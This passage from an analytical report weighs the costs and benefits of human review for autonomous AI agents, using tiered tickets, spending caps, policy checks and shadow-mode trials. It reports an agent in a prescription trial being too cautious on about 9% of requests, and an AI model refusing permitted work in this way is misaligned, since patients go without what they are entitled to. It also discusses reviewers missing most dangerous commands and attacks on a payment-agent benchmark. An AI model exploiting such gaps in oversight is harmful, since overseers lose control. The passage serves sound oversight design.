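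*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins to immediate, permanent changes. Suppose a better undo function cuts the loss per error from $600 to $300 on 1,000 of the middle-tier tickets. Without it, reviewing these tickets and covering the losses from missed errors costs $9,800 a month. With it, letting the agent act alone with a 5% audit costs $6,250. The saving is $3,550 a month, so the undo function is worth having if it costs less than that and staff notice errors in time to use it.

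**Spending caps.** If 600 middle-tier tickets are purchases under $50, the department can enforce a $50 cap in the purchasing software and move those tickets to the lowest tier. With a daily cap as well, this saves about 48 hours of review.

In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, software checked 25,640 requests against a written policy and denied 187. Most of the rest went through without human involvement. At five minutes per request, a person could review all the denials in under 16 hours, while reviewing every request would take more than 2,100 hours. At three of the benchmark's levels, nearly half the results came from a single attack session, so the results from those levels are weaker evidence about new attacks than the total suggests. A policy check also can't detect a payment that follows every rule but goes to the wrong supplier.

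A model can look for such errors, but it will miss some. Suppose a model flags 20% of middle-tier tickets, including 80% of the errors, and staff review only those. Review takes 50 hours instead of 250, which saves $12,000. Staff catch 48% of all errors instead of 60%, which adds $4,320 in losses. The change saves money overall with these figures, but it would lose money if an error cost more than about $1,670. The department should therefore test the model on known errors before letting it replace any human review.

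Better displays, such as the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, can also shorten reviews, but they may not help reviewers catch more errors.

### When delay does harm

The calculations so far assume that people make no mistakes when they do the work. If they do make mistakes, a company that withholds a task from a more accurate agent incurs avoidable losses. If people make errors at rate q, letting the agent act alone is worth b + (q − p)L more per case than leaving the work to people.

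Suppose people get 3% of the 1,000 top-tier tickets wrong, the agent would get 2% wrong, and each error costs $10,000. Leaving these tickets to people then costs an average of $100 per ticket in extra errors, plus the $10 benefit per ticket from the invoice example, for a total of $110,000 a month. When the agent makes fewer errors than people, delaying its autonomy costs more as errors become more expensive.

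This is a serious objection to keeping an agent out of high-stakes work indefinitely, but a weaker one to requiring approval. If reviewers catch 60% of the agent's errors, only 0.8% of tickets go wrong, which is better than either people or the agent alone. The agent and reviewer together would make fewer errors than people alone if the agent's own error rate was below 7.5%. The department could get evidence of that from 40 shadow-mode cases with no errors, or about 64 with one error, which would take only a few days.

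This could be too optimistic. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the agent's error rate would have to be below about 3.5%. Also, 40 cases can't rule out a rare failure that destroys a database or affects every ticket at once. A short trial followed by approval makes sense where the worst loss has a firm limit, but it isn't enough for an action that could ruin the company.

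Delay matters most to people who are waiting for something they need. In Utah's prescription trial, physicians thought the agent had been too cautious with about 9% of all requests. Published results don't show whether any of those patients went without medicine as a result. To learn how this caution affects patients, a regulator should measure how long they wait and how often they miss doses.

### Pressure from less careful competitors

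A company might accept all this and still worry that a rival will skip the reviews, charge less and take its customers. The rival could also learn faster, because its agents would be handling more kinds of work.

In the ticket example, a rival that reviews nothing spends $19,800 a month less than a company that reviews everything, but $5,100 more than one that uses tiers. Competition is therefore a good reason to stop reviewing harmless actions, but it is a reason to drop the remaining reviews only if the rival can avoid paying for its mistakes. If customers bear half the losses in both companies, the rival's own costs fall to $21,000 and the tiered company's to $26,700. The rival then spends $5,700 a month less, even though its total losses are higher.

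A company can be careless for a long time before a rare failure costs it money. If the rival's agent has the same one-in-100,000 chance of a $2 million loss as the invoice agent, its losses on 9,000 tickets a month average $180,000 a month, but the rival has about a 34% chance of getting through a year without such a loss. Managers at the careful company may therefore be comparing themselves with a rival that has just been lucky.

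Failures also destroy value and can delay adoption. A company that loses its customers' trust after an accident like the one at PocketOS may have to withdraw an agent that was mostly doing good work. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. One interview is thin evidence of a wider effect, but if the effect is real, it also hurts careful companies, whose customers may become wary because of another company's accident.

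The McKinsey survey offers some evidence that companies can be both careful and commercially successful. Its "high performers" were more likely than other respondents to say that their organisations had decided how and when a person must check a model's output. They were also more likely to be scaling up agents and working to prevent unauthorised actions. But there were only 92 high performers, and the survey doesn't show that oversight made them successful. Companies that use more agents may have both more to gain and more risks to control.

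Pressure can also come from a company's own targets. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official count of merged pull requests recorded the increase in speed but not the decline in human review. They advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A company can do that by itself, but making a rival pay for the harm the rival does to others requires liability rules or customers who insist on compensation in their contracts.
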